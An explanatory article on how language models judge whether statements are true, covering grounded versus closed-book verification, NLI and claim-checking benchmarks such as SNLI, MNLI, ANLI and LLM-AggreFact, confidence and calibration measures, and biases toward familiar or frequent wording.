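# Using language models to judge whether statements are true

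## What does it mean to ask a language model whether a statement is true?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. The product of these step-by-step probabilities is the probability of a whole passage:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_t p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

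A language model produces text by picking a likely token, appending it and repeating. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to follow instructions. People use them to check statements for many reasons, such as comparing a summary with its source, filtering errors out of machine-written text or settling a question.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. Each step compares the model's prediction for the next token in a real text with the token that actually follows, then changes the weights to make that token slightly more probable. (Some earlier models, such as Google's BERT, learned to fill a gap anywhere in a sentence instead.) A model that completes "Dante was born in" correctly has learned something about Dante. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can draw on from its weights alone.

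But nobody can look up an entry for Dante in a model's weights. A knowledge base such as Wikidata stores explicit facts about identified things, which an editor can look up, correct and trace to a source. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. GPT-3 assigned "London" a probability of 83% as the continuation of "Alan Turing was born in". For "Alan Turing married", it assigned "Sara Lavington" a probability of 21%, although Turing never married, a fact that Wikidata records explicitly. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but current models still answer by prediction when they have no outside source to consult.

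The prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it, including the question, the instructions and any document the user pastes in. It affects the current answer but does not change the model's weights, so a correction pasted into one conversation has no effect on an unconnected one. It can also contain information that was not in any training text, such as this morning's news or a private contract. A model can therefore base its verdict on the weights, the prompt or both, and the question "is this true?" does not specify which it should use.

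### Two tasks with different right answers

In grounded verification, a model decides whether a supplied text supports a statement, regardless of whether the statement is true. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) therefore counts a true claim as "not supported" if the document does not entail it. In closed-book verification, the model has no supplied text and cannot search. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines this task as producing a score between 0 and 1, from the words of the claim alone, that estimates the probability that the claim is correct. Its example claim is "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris".

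An example from 2005 shows how the two tasks differ. That year, the organisers of a research competition on "textual entailment" published a set of text pairs in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* of PASCAL, a European research network. One of the texts reads "Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon, visited Prague". Sharon left office in 2006. Here are four statements to judge against that text today; the second comes from the competition.

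| Case | Statement | Correct grounded verdict | Correct closed-book verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | Ariel Sharon has held office as Israel's prime minister. | Supported | True |
| Supported but false | Ariel Sharon is Israel's prime minister. | Supported | False |
| Unsupported but true | Ariel Sharon was born in 1928. | Not supported | True |
| Unsupported and false | Ariel Sharon was born in Prague. | Not supported | False |

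The two tasks have different correct answers only for the statements about Sharon's present office and year of birth. The other two statements can't show which task a model carried out, because a model that ignored the text and answered from its weights would get both right. If a test contains only statements like these, a model can appear to be using the text when it is only recalling facts from training.

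"Not supported" also covers two situations worth separating, since a text may contradict a statement or leave it open. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had to distinguish the two for *FEVER*, a large fact-checking dataset. Their example pairs the claim "Shakira is Canadian" with a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. They told annotators to choose "not enough info", even though most readers would call the claim refuted, because people can hold dual citizenship and annotators were not supposed to rely on their own knowledge of the world.

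Judging whether a text supports a statement requires some background knowledge. PASCAL's annotators accepted that "Guerrillas killed a peasant in the city of Flores" supports "Guerrillas killed a civilian", which follows only if the reader takes peasants to be civilians. Under the standard definition, repeated in NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), a text entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. "Typically" and "most likely" leave room for dispute. In 2005 two annotators disagreed on about a fifth of the pairs, and the organisers discarded those pairs. As a rough working rule, a reader may use general knowledge to interpret the text but not to replace it, though the exact boundary varies a little between datasets.

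A failed grounded check is only weak evidence that a statement is false. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI research agents, states, "Non-verification is not evidence of falsehood." The strict automatic checker in that study certified only 23% of the real claims, although most of the rest were also supported.

### Origins

Grounded verification grew out of that 2005 competition, which supplied 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing. Most entrants scored between 50% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) expanded the task to 570,152 pairs under the name natural language inference (NLI). Each pair has a premise (the text taken as given) and a hypothesis (the statement to judge), and is labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. About 2,500 crowd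 workers wrote the hypotheses from photo captions: for "Two dogs are running through a field", an entailed caption might be "There are animals outdoors". A successor, MNLI, followed in 2018 with premises from nine kinds of source, as *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes. FEVER (Thorne and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims made by rewriting Wikipedia sentences, and requires a system to find the relevant passages before labelling a claim. Closed-book verification began separately with *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which proposed that a model might itself serve as a store of facts. It counted a model as knowing that Dante was born in Florence if the model could fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___". *Language Models as Fact Checkers?* (Khabsa, Li and colleagues, 2020) combined the two lines of work by testing a language model on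 FEVER's claims without access to Wikipedia. The model beat random guessing but not the systems that consulted explicit knowledge. The usual benchmark for grounded verification is now LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims and documents released with *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small, cheap checking models.

### Five ways to get a verdict

The simplest way is to ask the model and read the answer it generates, such as "true" or "false", or "supported" or "not supported". Many current models generate intermediate text, called thinking, before the answer. This method works with any chatbot because it requires only the output text, but it doesn't distinguish a near-certain "true" from one that was about as likely as "false".

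The probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false" are a finer signal than the word it outputs. If it gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, then "true" has 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% of the probability given to the two answers. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) used a version of this called P(True), in which the model answers a question and then evaluates the probability that its answer is correct. The method needs token probabilities, which have become harder to get. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming interfaces among those that do not return them, and Do Rosario and Atef found that OpenAI's interface rejects requests for GPT-6 Astra's token probabilities.

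Some companies now sell models built to fill this gap. A "decision model" generates no prose; it returns one option from a fixed list, with a probability attached. According to Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, models of this type held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026. (Hobbs and Hinson work for a company that sells a competing checker, which uses decision models as components.)

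When token probabilities are unavailable, a user can ask the model to state its confidence, usually as a number from 0 to 100. This requires only the output text and adds little computation. However, the model generates this number as text, and models tend to produce a few round figures. When Merdjanovska and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-32B label the sentiment of sentences in a standard dataset, it used eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Having so few values limits where a user can set a cutoff for discarding answers. Discarding the least confident 23.6% gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but getting past 98% meant discarding 39.7%, because no confidence value allowed a cutoff in between.

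Another option that needs only output text is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use the share of answers that agree on a verdict as the confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues drew four samples, which takes about four times as much computation as a single answer. With four answers to a yes-or-no question, the leading verdict's share can only be 50%, 75% or 100%, so this measure is also coarse unless the user samples many more answers.

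A probe works differently, because it bypasses the model's output. While a network processes a statement it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, its activations. A researcher records these for many statements of known truth value and trains a small classifier on them, often of the form

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ holds the activations, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are what the classifier learns, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Running a probe costs about as much as a single pass through the model, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note in their survey. It does require access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial systems for anyone outside the company, and it requires labelled statements to learn from.

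A score of 0.9 means different things across these methods. A stated confidence and a decision model's probability estimate different things, according to do Rosario and Atef, who decline to print the two in the same table.

### Measuring the verdicts

Plain accuracy is misleading when most statements have the same correct answer. If 90 of 100 statements have support, a checker that approves everything is 90% accurate but catches none of the unsupported ones. Balanced accuracy instead averages the share of supported (or true) statements that the checker approves and the share of unsupported (or false) ones that it rejects, so this checker gets (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial decision models that each approved about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 78%. The best systems on LLM-AggreFact scored about 79.5%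 in November 2026.

An average can hide which kind of mistake a checker makes. The false-verification rate measures the more dangerous kind. It is the share of unsupported statements that the checker approves, so a checker that passes 20 out of 100 unsupported statements has a rate of 20%. Do Rosario and Atef ran the decision model Jev and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims and found balanced accuracies of 73.27% and 73.83%, a difference well within the noise. But of the 198 unsupported claims, Jev approved 23.23% and GPT-6 Astra 14.14%, which is a clear difference for someone who wants to stop false statements getting through. The rate also depends heavily on the material. In *Beyond fabrication*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of 53 claims that could not be traced to their sources, or 36%.

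Both measures require a yes-or-no verdict. When a method gives a score instead, researchers usually report ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Researchers also use ROC-AUC to test whether a model's confidence is higher on the verdicts it gets right than on those it gets wrong. A model can separate true statements from false ones well but separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones poorly, so it matters which ROC-AUC a paper reports.

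A model is well calibrated if 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. Expected calibration error, the common summary, groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. If half the verdicts have 90% confidence and 70% of them are correct, while the other half have 60% confidence and 60% of them are correct, the error is (20 + 0) / 2 = 10 percentage points. As Lin and colleagues point out, good calibration alone does not make confidence useful. A model that is right on 70% of statements and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which verdicts to doubt.

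## How well do models judge a statement against a text they are given?

The best systems of November 2026 score about 20 points below perfect on LLM-AggreFact. Some of those points are lost to real mistakes, and others to the human labels that researchers score the systems against. The older NLI datasets had a different problem, because a program could get many of the answers right without reading the premise.

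### How people built the NLI datasets

For SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), Bowman and colleagues showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and asked them to write three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. Each new caption therefore had a label from the start, and the three labels were equally common.

Requiring both captions to describe the same photo also settled what counts as a contradiction. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same sinking. But if annotators always assume that two sentences describe one event, a sentence about somebody's lunch contradicts a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment, which is absurd. With a shared photo, workers could assume a single scene without having to count such unrelated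 sentences as contradictions.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI (Multi-Genre NLI), a dataset built with the same method as SNLI but from different texts. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. Five of the genres are missing from the training data, so researchers can test models on unfamiliar kinds of text. ESIM, one of the best models of the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI but only about 72% on MNLI.

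### Getting the answer without the premise

If a dataset tests inference, a program given only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always picks the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this with a simple classifier that used only the words and short word sequences in each hypothesis. It labeled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly, while always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test with a neural network on ten datasets. On six of them, the network did better than always choosing the most common label. On one, it reached 86.6% without the premise, when the best published result was 80.6%.

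This happens because the workers had to write three captions for every photo and developed habits. One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the false caption, the worker wrote that the woman is not taking money for her sticks. Across the dataset, words like "no" and "nobody" are strong signs of contradiction. For the caption that might be true, the worker wrote that she was helping to provide for her family, a motive that no photo could confirm. Purpose clauses and longer sentences therefore suggest "neutral". True captions tend to be vaguer than the premise, with "animal" in place of "dog" or "at least three people" in place of an exact description.

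The instructions probably made this worse. Their example of a true caption was "There are animals outdoors", and "outdoors" was the word most strongly associated with entailment. The word "cat" is associated with contradiction, probably because many of the photos show dogs and swapping the animal is a quick way to write something false.

To measure how much the models of the time depended on such clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test data into easy items, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The strongest of three NLI models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. A model that relied entirely on the clues would have failed the hard items, so these models made some use of the premise, but much less than their overall scores suggested.

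Deleting the easy items doesn't fix the dataset. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that a hypothesis is entailed or neutral. Even without such clues, a model can answer without using the premise by relying on what it learned about the subject in training.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool models. An annotator received a premise and a target label, then wrote a hypothesis that a current model might misjudge. If the model got it wrong, other people checked the label. This was repeated for three rounds, each against stronger models that had trained on the previous round's examples. RoBERTa, a strong model of 2019, scored 43.0% on the third round after training on ANLI. A version that never saw the premises scored 41.5%, so seeing them improved accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

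The large models of 2024 did better, though ANLI was still hard for them. *Lost in Inference* tested the base versions of six open models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The largest was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Most did poorly until the prompt included at least one worked example. With a few examples, the best models reached 80% to 90% on some of the older datasets, but none passed 70% on ANLI's third round. The paper also found that test items leaking into the training text had almost no effect on the scores.

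### Disagreement among annotators

The same researchers read 40 of the MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found all of them open to dispute. To measure the disagreement, they used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled each pair. In one pair, the premise is that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. Of the 100 people, 69 called this a contradiction and 31 neutral. Llama chose neutral, which counts as an error. In another pair, the speaker thought that working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's best. Llama said this followed, as did 66 of the 100 people, but MNLI's official label is neutral, so that also counts as an error.

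The official test labels in SNLI and MNLI are the majority choice of five people, and all five agreed on only about 58% of the pairs. When *Lost in Inference* replaced the official labels with the majority choice of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators, 25% of the SNLI labels and 32% of the MNLI labels changed. ChaosNLI's pairs are harder than average, so the share of labels that would change across the full datasets is probably lower. Llama's accuracy on the MNLI pairs rose from 64.0% with the official labels to 69.7% with the new ones.

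By 2024, developers had mostly stopped reporting NLI results for large models. Most evidence about newer models comes from claim checking, in which models judge statements from summaries and chatbot answers against a text that may be a whole article.

### Checking a whole answer

Suppose a chatbot summarises a medical report and writes, "The trial enrolled 400 patients and found that the drug halved the risk of stroke." According to the report, the trial did enrol 400 patients, but the risk fell by 30%. A single verdict on the sentence would not show which half is wrong. A typical checking system works in four steps.

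1. **Split the text into claims.** Here there are two, one about the number of patients and one about the risk of stroke. In *ProvenanceTrace* (2026), a checking system for financial and general text, a language model proposes the claims. A second stage compares each one with the original sentence to make sure it is clear and makes only one assertion.
2. **Select the evidence for each claim.** *ProvenanceTrace* matches claims to passages by structure, specialist terms and meaning, and sends numerical claims through a stricter check. For a short document, a system can skip this step and supply the whole text.
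3. **Judge each claim against its evidence.** This is the NLI task again, usually with two labels, "supported" and "not supported". The claim about 400 patients passes and the claim about stroke fails.
4. **Combine the verdicts.** The usual rule is strict: a sentence passes only if every claim in it passes, so this one fails.

Each step can go wrong. A claim taken out of its paragraph may lose its meaning. No one can check "This is not considered overpopulation", a statement from one of the standard datasets, without knowing what "this" refers to. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had a language model screen statements from 14 fact-checking datasets, and discarded about 42% of the examples because the statement was ambiguous or uncheckable on its own. If the second step misses the relevant passage, even a perfect judge will reject a claim that the document supports.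 *Factcheck-Bench* (2024) supplies human labels for the intermediate steps as well as the final verdict, so that users can see which step failed.

The strict rule for combining verdicts, which approves a sentence only if every claim in it is approved, catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. If a checker approves 90% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it will approve a fully supported sentence with five claims only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time.

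Hobbs and Hinson found both effects in their own product, GauntletScore, which splits each claim into parts and checks them with two or three models. They compared it with using one of those models, a decision model, to check the whole claim with a single question. GauntletScore rejected 77.2% of unsupported claims, against 66.6% for the single model, but approved only 81.9% of supported ones, against 89.1%. Its largest gain was on summaries of news articles, where it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries and the single model caught 21. Most of the extra catches had one wrong detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. GauntletScore did worst relative to the single model at approving supported claims from Wikipedia, with 71% approved against 88%. It often rejected fair paraphrases there, or claims that included a trivial detail not in the source. Splitting explains only part of these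 differences, because GauntletScore also uses more models.

### Small checkers and general judges

Checking an answer claim by claim takes many calls to a model, so price matters. According to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, a page about the LLM-AggreFact benchmark from when GPT-4 was a common judge, checking an answer with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as generating it. Running the benchmark's examples through GPT-4 could cost $100, while a small model could cost as little as $1.

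MiniCheck was the best-known attempt to make a small model good enough at checking claims against a text. Its developers trained small models for this one task, using artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims. For the later version, with 7 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), they trained an existing open model on 14,000 examples from the ANLI dataset and 21,000 generated by Llama 3.1 405B. In 2024 this version led the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, ahead of general models many times its size.

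The alternative is to give a general model the document and the claim and ask whether the document supports the claim. When Seo and colleagues compared 12 general models with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, the best was OpenAI's o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt. Adding those examples helped every general model but one. MiniCheck fell furthest behind o1 on claims that required combining several facts from the document. But Do Rosario and Atef list faults that general models have as judges, including a preference for text they generated themselves, which is a reason not to let a model check its own answers.

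By autumn 2026 decision models had overtaken both. The top five scores on the leaderboard, which Hobbs and Hinson copied on 9 November and rechecked on 15 November, ranged from 78.5% for Liquid AI's d1-ultra to 79.5% for Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max. GauntletScore scored 79.51%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78.5% to 80.5%, which is wide enough to make the order of the leading systems nearly meaningless. The company ran that test itself and published its verdict on every claim, so anyone can recompute the score. It keeps the code and the names of the component models secret, so outsiders can't repeat the run.

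General models are about as accurate as these specialists. GauntletScore includes an unnamed general-purpose frontier model as one of its components. Hobbs and Hinson gave that model 2,992 of the test claims with a single instruction, and it scored 79.6%. The full system scored 80.0% on the same claims, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

GPT-6 Astra scored much lower, about 74%, in Do Rosario and Atef's comparison, but they used a different and much smaller set of claims. Jev scored 73% on the same 495 claims, compared with 78.7% on the leaderboard. They also ran GPT-6 Astra with little or no thinking. At their main setting, it generated no thinking for 407 of the claims. A higher setting raised its score by only 0.3 points, but the prompt still told the model not to show any reasoning, and they didn't try a prompt that invited reasoning.

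### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Do Rosario and Atef paid about 5 cents per thousand claims for Jev and $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the counts behind their scores make it less clear that the cheaper one is the better choice.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims approved (of 297) | 243 | 218 |
| Supported claims rejected | 54 | 79 |
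| Unsupported claims approved (of 198) | 46 | 28 |
| Unsupported claims rejected | 152 | 170 |
| Balanced accuracy over all 495 claims | (81.8 + 76.8) / 2 = 79.3% | (73.4 + 85.9) / 2 = 79.6% |
| False-verification rate | 46 / 198 = 23.2% | 28 / 198 = 14.1% |

Jev accepts more claims, whether or not the text supports them. Its accuracy rises by 8.4 points on supported claims and falls by 9.1 points on unsupported ones, so balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two, barely changes.

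(The balanced accuracies here are higher than the 73% and 74% above because those follow the leaderboard's method, which scores each of the benchmark's 11 datasets separately and averages the results. That method gives great weight to a few claims. One of the datasets contributes only four unsupported claims to this sample, so a single changed verdict there moves the overall average by more than a point, about twice the gap between the two models.)

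Which model is better depends on the job. If 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 sentences were unsupported, then at the rates in the table, Jev would miss 23 of them and GPT-6 Astra would miss 14. But Jev would also wrongly reject about 164 of the 900 supported sentences, and GPT-6 Astra about 239. GPT-6 Astra would therefore catch nine more errors but raise about 75 more false alarms. That is worthwhile for a court filing, but probably not for a draft that an editor will read anyway.

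In Hobbs and Hinson's comparison, too, the general model wrongly approved fewer unsupported claims, about 20%, compared with about a third for the two decision models. These are only two small comparisons, and one used unnamed models, so it's too early to say that decision models are more permissive in general.

A user can make a permissive checker stricter by accepting only its most confident verdicts. When Do Rosario and Atef kept the 56% of verdicts in which Jev was most confident, the false-verification rate among them fell to 10.7%, but the other 44% still had to be judged some other way. They also simulated sending the doubtful claims to GPT-6 Astra. The combination cost about a third as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, with no detectable change in balanced accuracy, but it approved 19.2% of unsupported claims. Sending a similar share of randomly chosen claims saved about as much, also with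 no detectable loss of accuracy.

Both authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim verification, and Do Rosario founded it. They buy access to both models at normal prices and have published every prediction.

### How much of the error lies in the labels?

Seo and colleagues investigated how often the checkers are right and the labels wrong. They had four general models judge 1,749 examples from the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact and three others. When a model disagreed with the human label, three other automatic judges examined its reasoning. In 344 examples, a model had rejected the human label for reasons that looked sound. Two people then inspected each of these examples.

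Of the 344 examples, the models were wrong on 68, the label was wrong on 117, and the right answer was open to dispute on the other 159. Mislabelled and ambiguous examples together made up 16% of the whole set. The answer to one disputed example depends on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" and "United" are both names for Manchester United. Others had vague wording or a rounded figure, such as 1,000 where the document has 1,000.3.

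Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck from second to fifth among the nine models that Seo and colleagues compared, behind o1 and two open reasoning models it had previously beaten. Every score rose. On macro F1, which gives both verdicts equal weight, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 76.0 to 86.0 and o1 from 72.7 to 85.4, so more than 40% of each model's apparent error disappeared.

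That share may be too high. People reviewed only examples that models had flagged, so the process could not correct wrong labels that all the models accepted. The annotators, five of the paper's authors, also read the models' reasoning before deciding, and its fluency may have persuaded them. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models that had flagged the examples, but other general models probably make many of the same judgments.

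Still, the corrections are in the datasets where today's checkers score worst. The table shows nimble-v4-max's three lowest and three highest scores on the leaderboard's datasets, along with the number of unsupported examples in Seo and colleagues' sample before and after they cleaned it.

| Dataset | nimble-v4-max, November 2026 | Unsupported examples before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
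| ExpertQA | 60.4% | 50 | 29 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 67.6% | 47 | 21 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 73.3% | 50 | 31 |
| LFQA | 89.0% | 50 | 41 |
| REVEAL | 89.0% | 50 | 42 |
| RAGTruth | 90.5% | 50 | 43 |

This match arises partly because people inspected more examples from datasets where models often disagreed with the labels. Still, it suggests that a score of 60% on ExpertQA, where all the leading systems do about equally badly, is due as much to the dataset as to the checkers.

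The 2026 comparisons used the original labels. In Do Rosario and Atef's comparison, Jev and GPT-6 Astra were both marked wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, three times the number expected if their mistakes were independent. Some of those 66 claims are probably hard for both models, and others probably have incorrect labels. People would have to reread the documents to tell which are which.

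## Does the model follow the given text or what it already believes?

A grounded verdict should depend only on the supplied text. But a model may judge a statement supported, whatever the text contains, if the statement appeared many times in its training data. NLI researchers use the term "attestation bias" for the tendency to label a premise as entailing a hypothesis because the hypothesis is familiar. As with the statements about Ariel Sharon, the bias shows only on items where the text and what the model learned in training point to different verdicts, so researchers build tests from such items.

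### Random premises

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023), McKenna, Li and colleagues ran three experiments on the large models of the time: Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B. Their main dataset, Levy/Holt, pairs short sentences that name the same two things, so whether one entails the other depends on the verbs. They used 1,784 pairs chosen to test whether a model can tell the direction of entailment. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but not the reverse, since a company can come to own something in other ways.

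The researchers showed each model each hypothesis by itself and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", they counted the hypothesis as familiar. They then replaced the verb phrase in every premise with one drawn at random from other pairs. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the altered premise, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. A random premise rarely entails the hypothesis, so nearly every "entails" verdict is an error.

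GPT-3.5 made this error on 41.3% of the pairs with a familiar hypothesis and 18.8% of the other pairs, or 2.2 times as often. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Those two models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, so McKenna and colleagues traced the bias to that first stage of training.

When the researchers read the altered pairs, they found that the random premise did entail the hypothesis in 9.6% of them, and another 3.8% were undecidable. "Entails" is the right answer for the 9.6% but was counted as an error, so the error rates are somewhat too high. However, random replacement should produce such pairs about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar hypotheses. If so, they can't explain why one error rate is twice the other.

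Adding an instruction to disregard whether the statements were true lowered GPT-3.5's error rates only to 39.0% and 17.6%. The model became slightly less likely to answer "entails" in general, and the gap between the two rates stayed almost the same.

The researchers measured the bias's effect on the unaltered pairs by separating those where familiarity suggests the right verdict from those where it suggests the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when familiarity helped and 10.8 when it misled. LLaMA fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM from 79.1 to 31.5. In a smaller check, GPT-4 also did worse on the misleading pairs.

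*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the bias does harm only when the premise is unfamiliar. Whatever follows from a true premise is also true, so if the model already accepts the premise, the truth of the hypothesis is a fair guide to whether it follows. This holds only on average, since "Google owns YouTube" doesn't entail "Google bought YouTube" even though both are familiar. The argument still suggests that users should worry most about texts such as private contracts and novels, whose premises weren't in the model's training data. What the model learned in training may be no guide to what those texts support.

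### Changing the names

If a model recognises an entailment by its logic, changing the names in both sentences should not change its answer. McKenna and colleagues tested this by replacing the names with placeholders, rarely mentioned real names or frequently mentioned real names. The table shows GPT-3.5's recall, the share of truly entailed pairs that it labelled "entails".

| Names used | Example premise | Recall |
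|---|---|---|
| Original | India exports tons of rice | 92.3% |
| Placeholders | location X exports tons of food Y | 75.7% |
| Rare names | Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies | 66.5% |
| Common names | Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith | 55.3% |

In each case the hypothesis only drops "tons of", so the inference is trivial. Yet the model missed 8% of the entailed pairs with their original names and 45% when those names were replaced with common ones. McKenna and colleagues concluded that a model uses names to retrieve what it has memorised.

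Some of the drop may occur because models reject odd sentences, such as one about Helsinki exporting apples. But the sentences with rare names are just as odd, and all three models did better on those. The researchers suggest that models find it harder to draw new inferences about things they have read a lot about.

### Rare words and common words

A model can also guess without any relevant memory, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones. "Sprint" is rarer than "run", and sprinting entails running. A model could therefore do fairly well by answering "entails" whenever the premise has the rarer verb, without using either verb's meaning. McKenna and colleagues call this relative-frequency bias. They estimated how common each verb phrase was from Google's counts of words in books, then gave the models random premises with placeholders for names. When the premise had the rarer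 verb, LLaMA wrongly answered "entails" 1.6 times as often, GPT-3.5 1.8 times and PaLM 2.0 times.

The flaw in the random premises matters more here because a random premise that does entail its hypothesis will usually have the more specific, and therefore rarer, verb. Some of the extra "entails" verdicts were therefore probably correct.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found the same pattern in NLI training data. In four datasets, the verbs in entailed hypotheses were more common on average than those in their premises, though the difference was small in MNLI. They also compared verbs in WordNet, a database that links verbs such as "whisper" to more general ones such as "talk", and found the general verbs about three times as common. The shortcut therefore works because specific verbs entail more general ones, which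 tend to be more common.

Cheng and colleagues then trained four open models on NLI pairs that were counterfactual but logically valid, which ought to discourage a model from relying on remembered facts. They compared the models' scores on pairs where word frequency suggests the right verdict and pairs where it suggests the wrong one. Llama 3 8B improved from 74.0 to 85.2 where frequency helped, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 where it misled. The gap grew from 12 points to 23, which is why Cheng and colleagues say that training strengthens the shortcut. However, the models mostly got better at the pairs that the shortcut can solve, without becoming much worse at the misleading ones. A researcher who looked only at the overall score would have mistaken this for better reasoning. The largest model, Llama 3 70B, barely changed on either kind of pair.

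### Believable conclusions

Psychologists described a similar bias in people decades ago. Belief bias is the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, or invalid because it isn't. The standard test uses syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, whether or not the premises are in fact true. Here are two examples from Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*:

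- **Valid but unbelievable:** All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
- **Invalid but believable:** All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

The first argument is valid because anyone who accepted both premises would have to accept the conclusion. The second is invalid even though all three statements are true, because its premises could still be true if roses were trees.

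Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They measured the gap in accuracy between syllogisms where logic and believability agree and those where the two conflict. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points. It was under 2 points for the four most accurate models (GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6) and 46.9 points for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

The large gaps probably have little to do with belief. Half of the syllogisms use made-up words, as in "All blargs are zimons", and the study counts all of those conclusions as unbelievable. Most valid syllogisms therefore fall in the group where logic and belief conflict, and most invalid ones in the group where they agree. By the study's own counts, a program that rejected every argument would get 64 of the 82 agreeing items right and 20 of the 78 conflicting ones, so it would show a gap of 52 points without having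 any beliefs. Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like that program, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. Two models that accepted too many arguments, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct, had negative gaps, as one would expect if the measure mainly reflects how readily a model accepts arguments. The small gaps of the top four models are more trustworthy, since those models got at least 99% of all items right.

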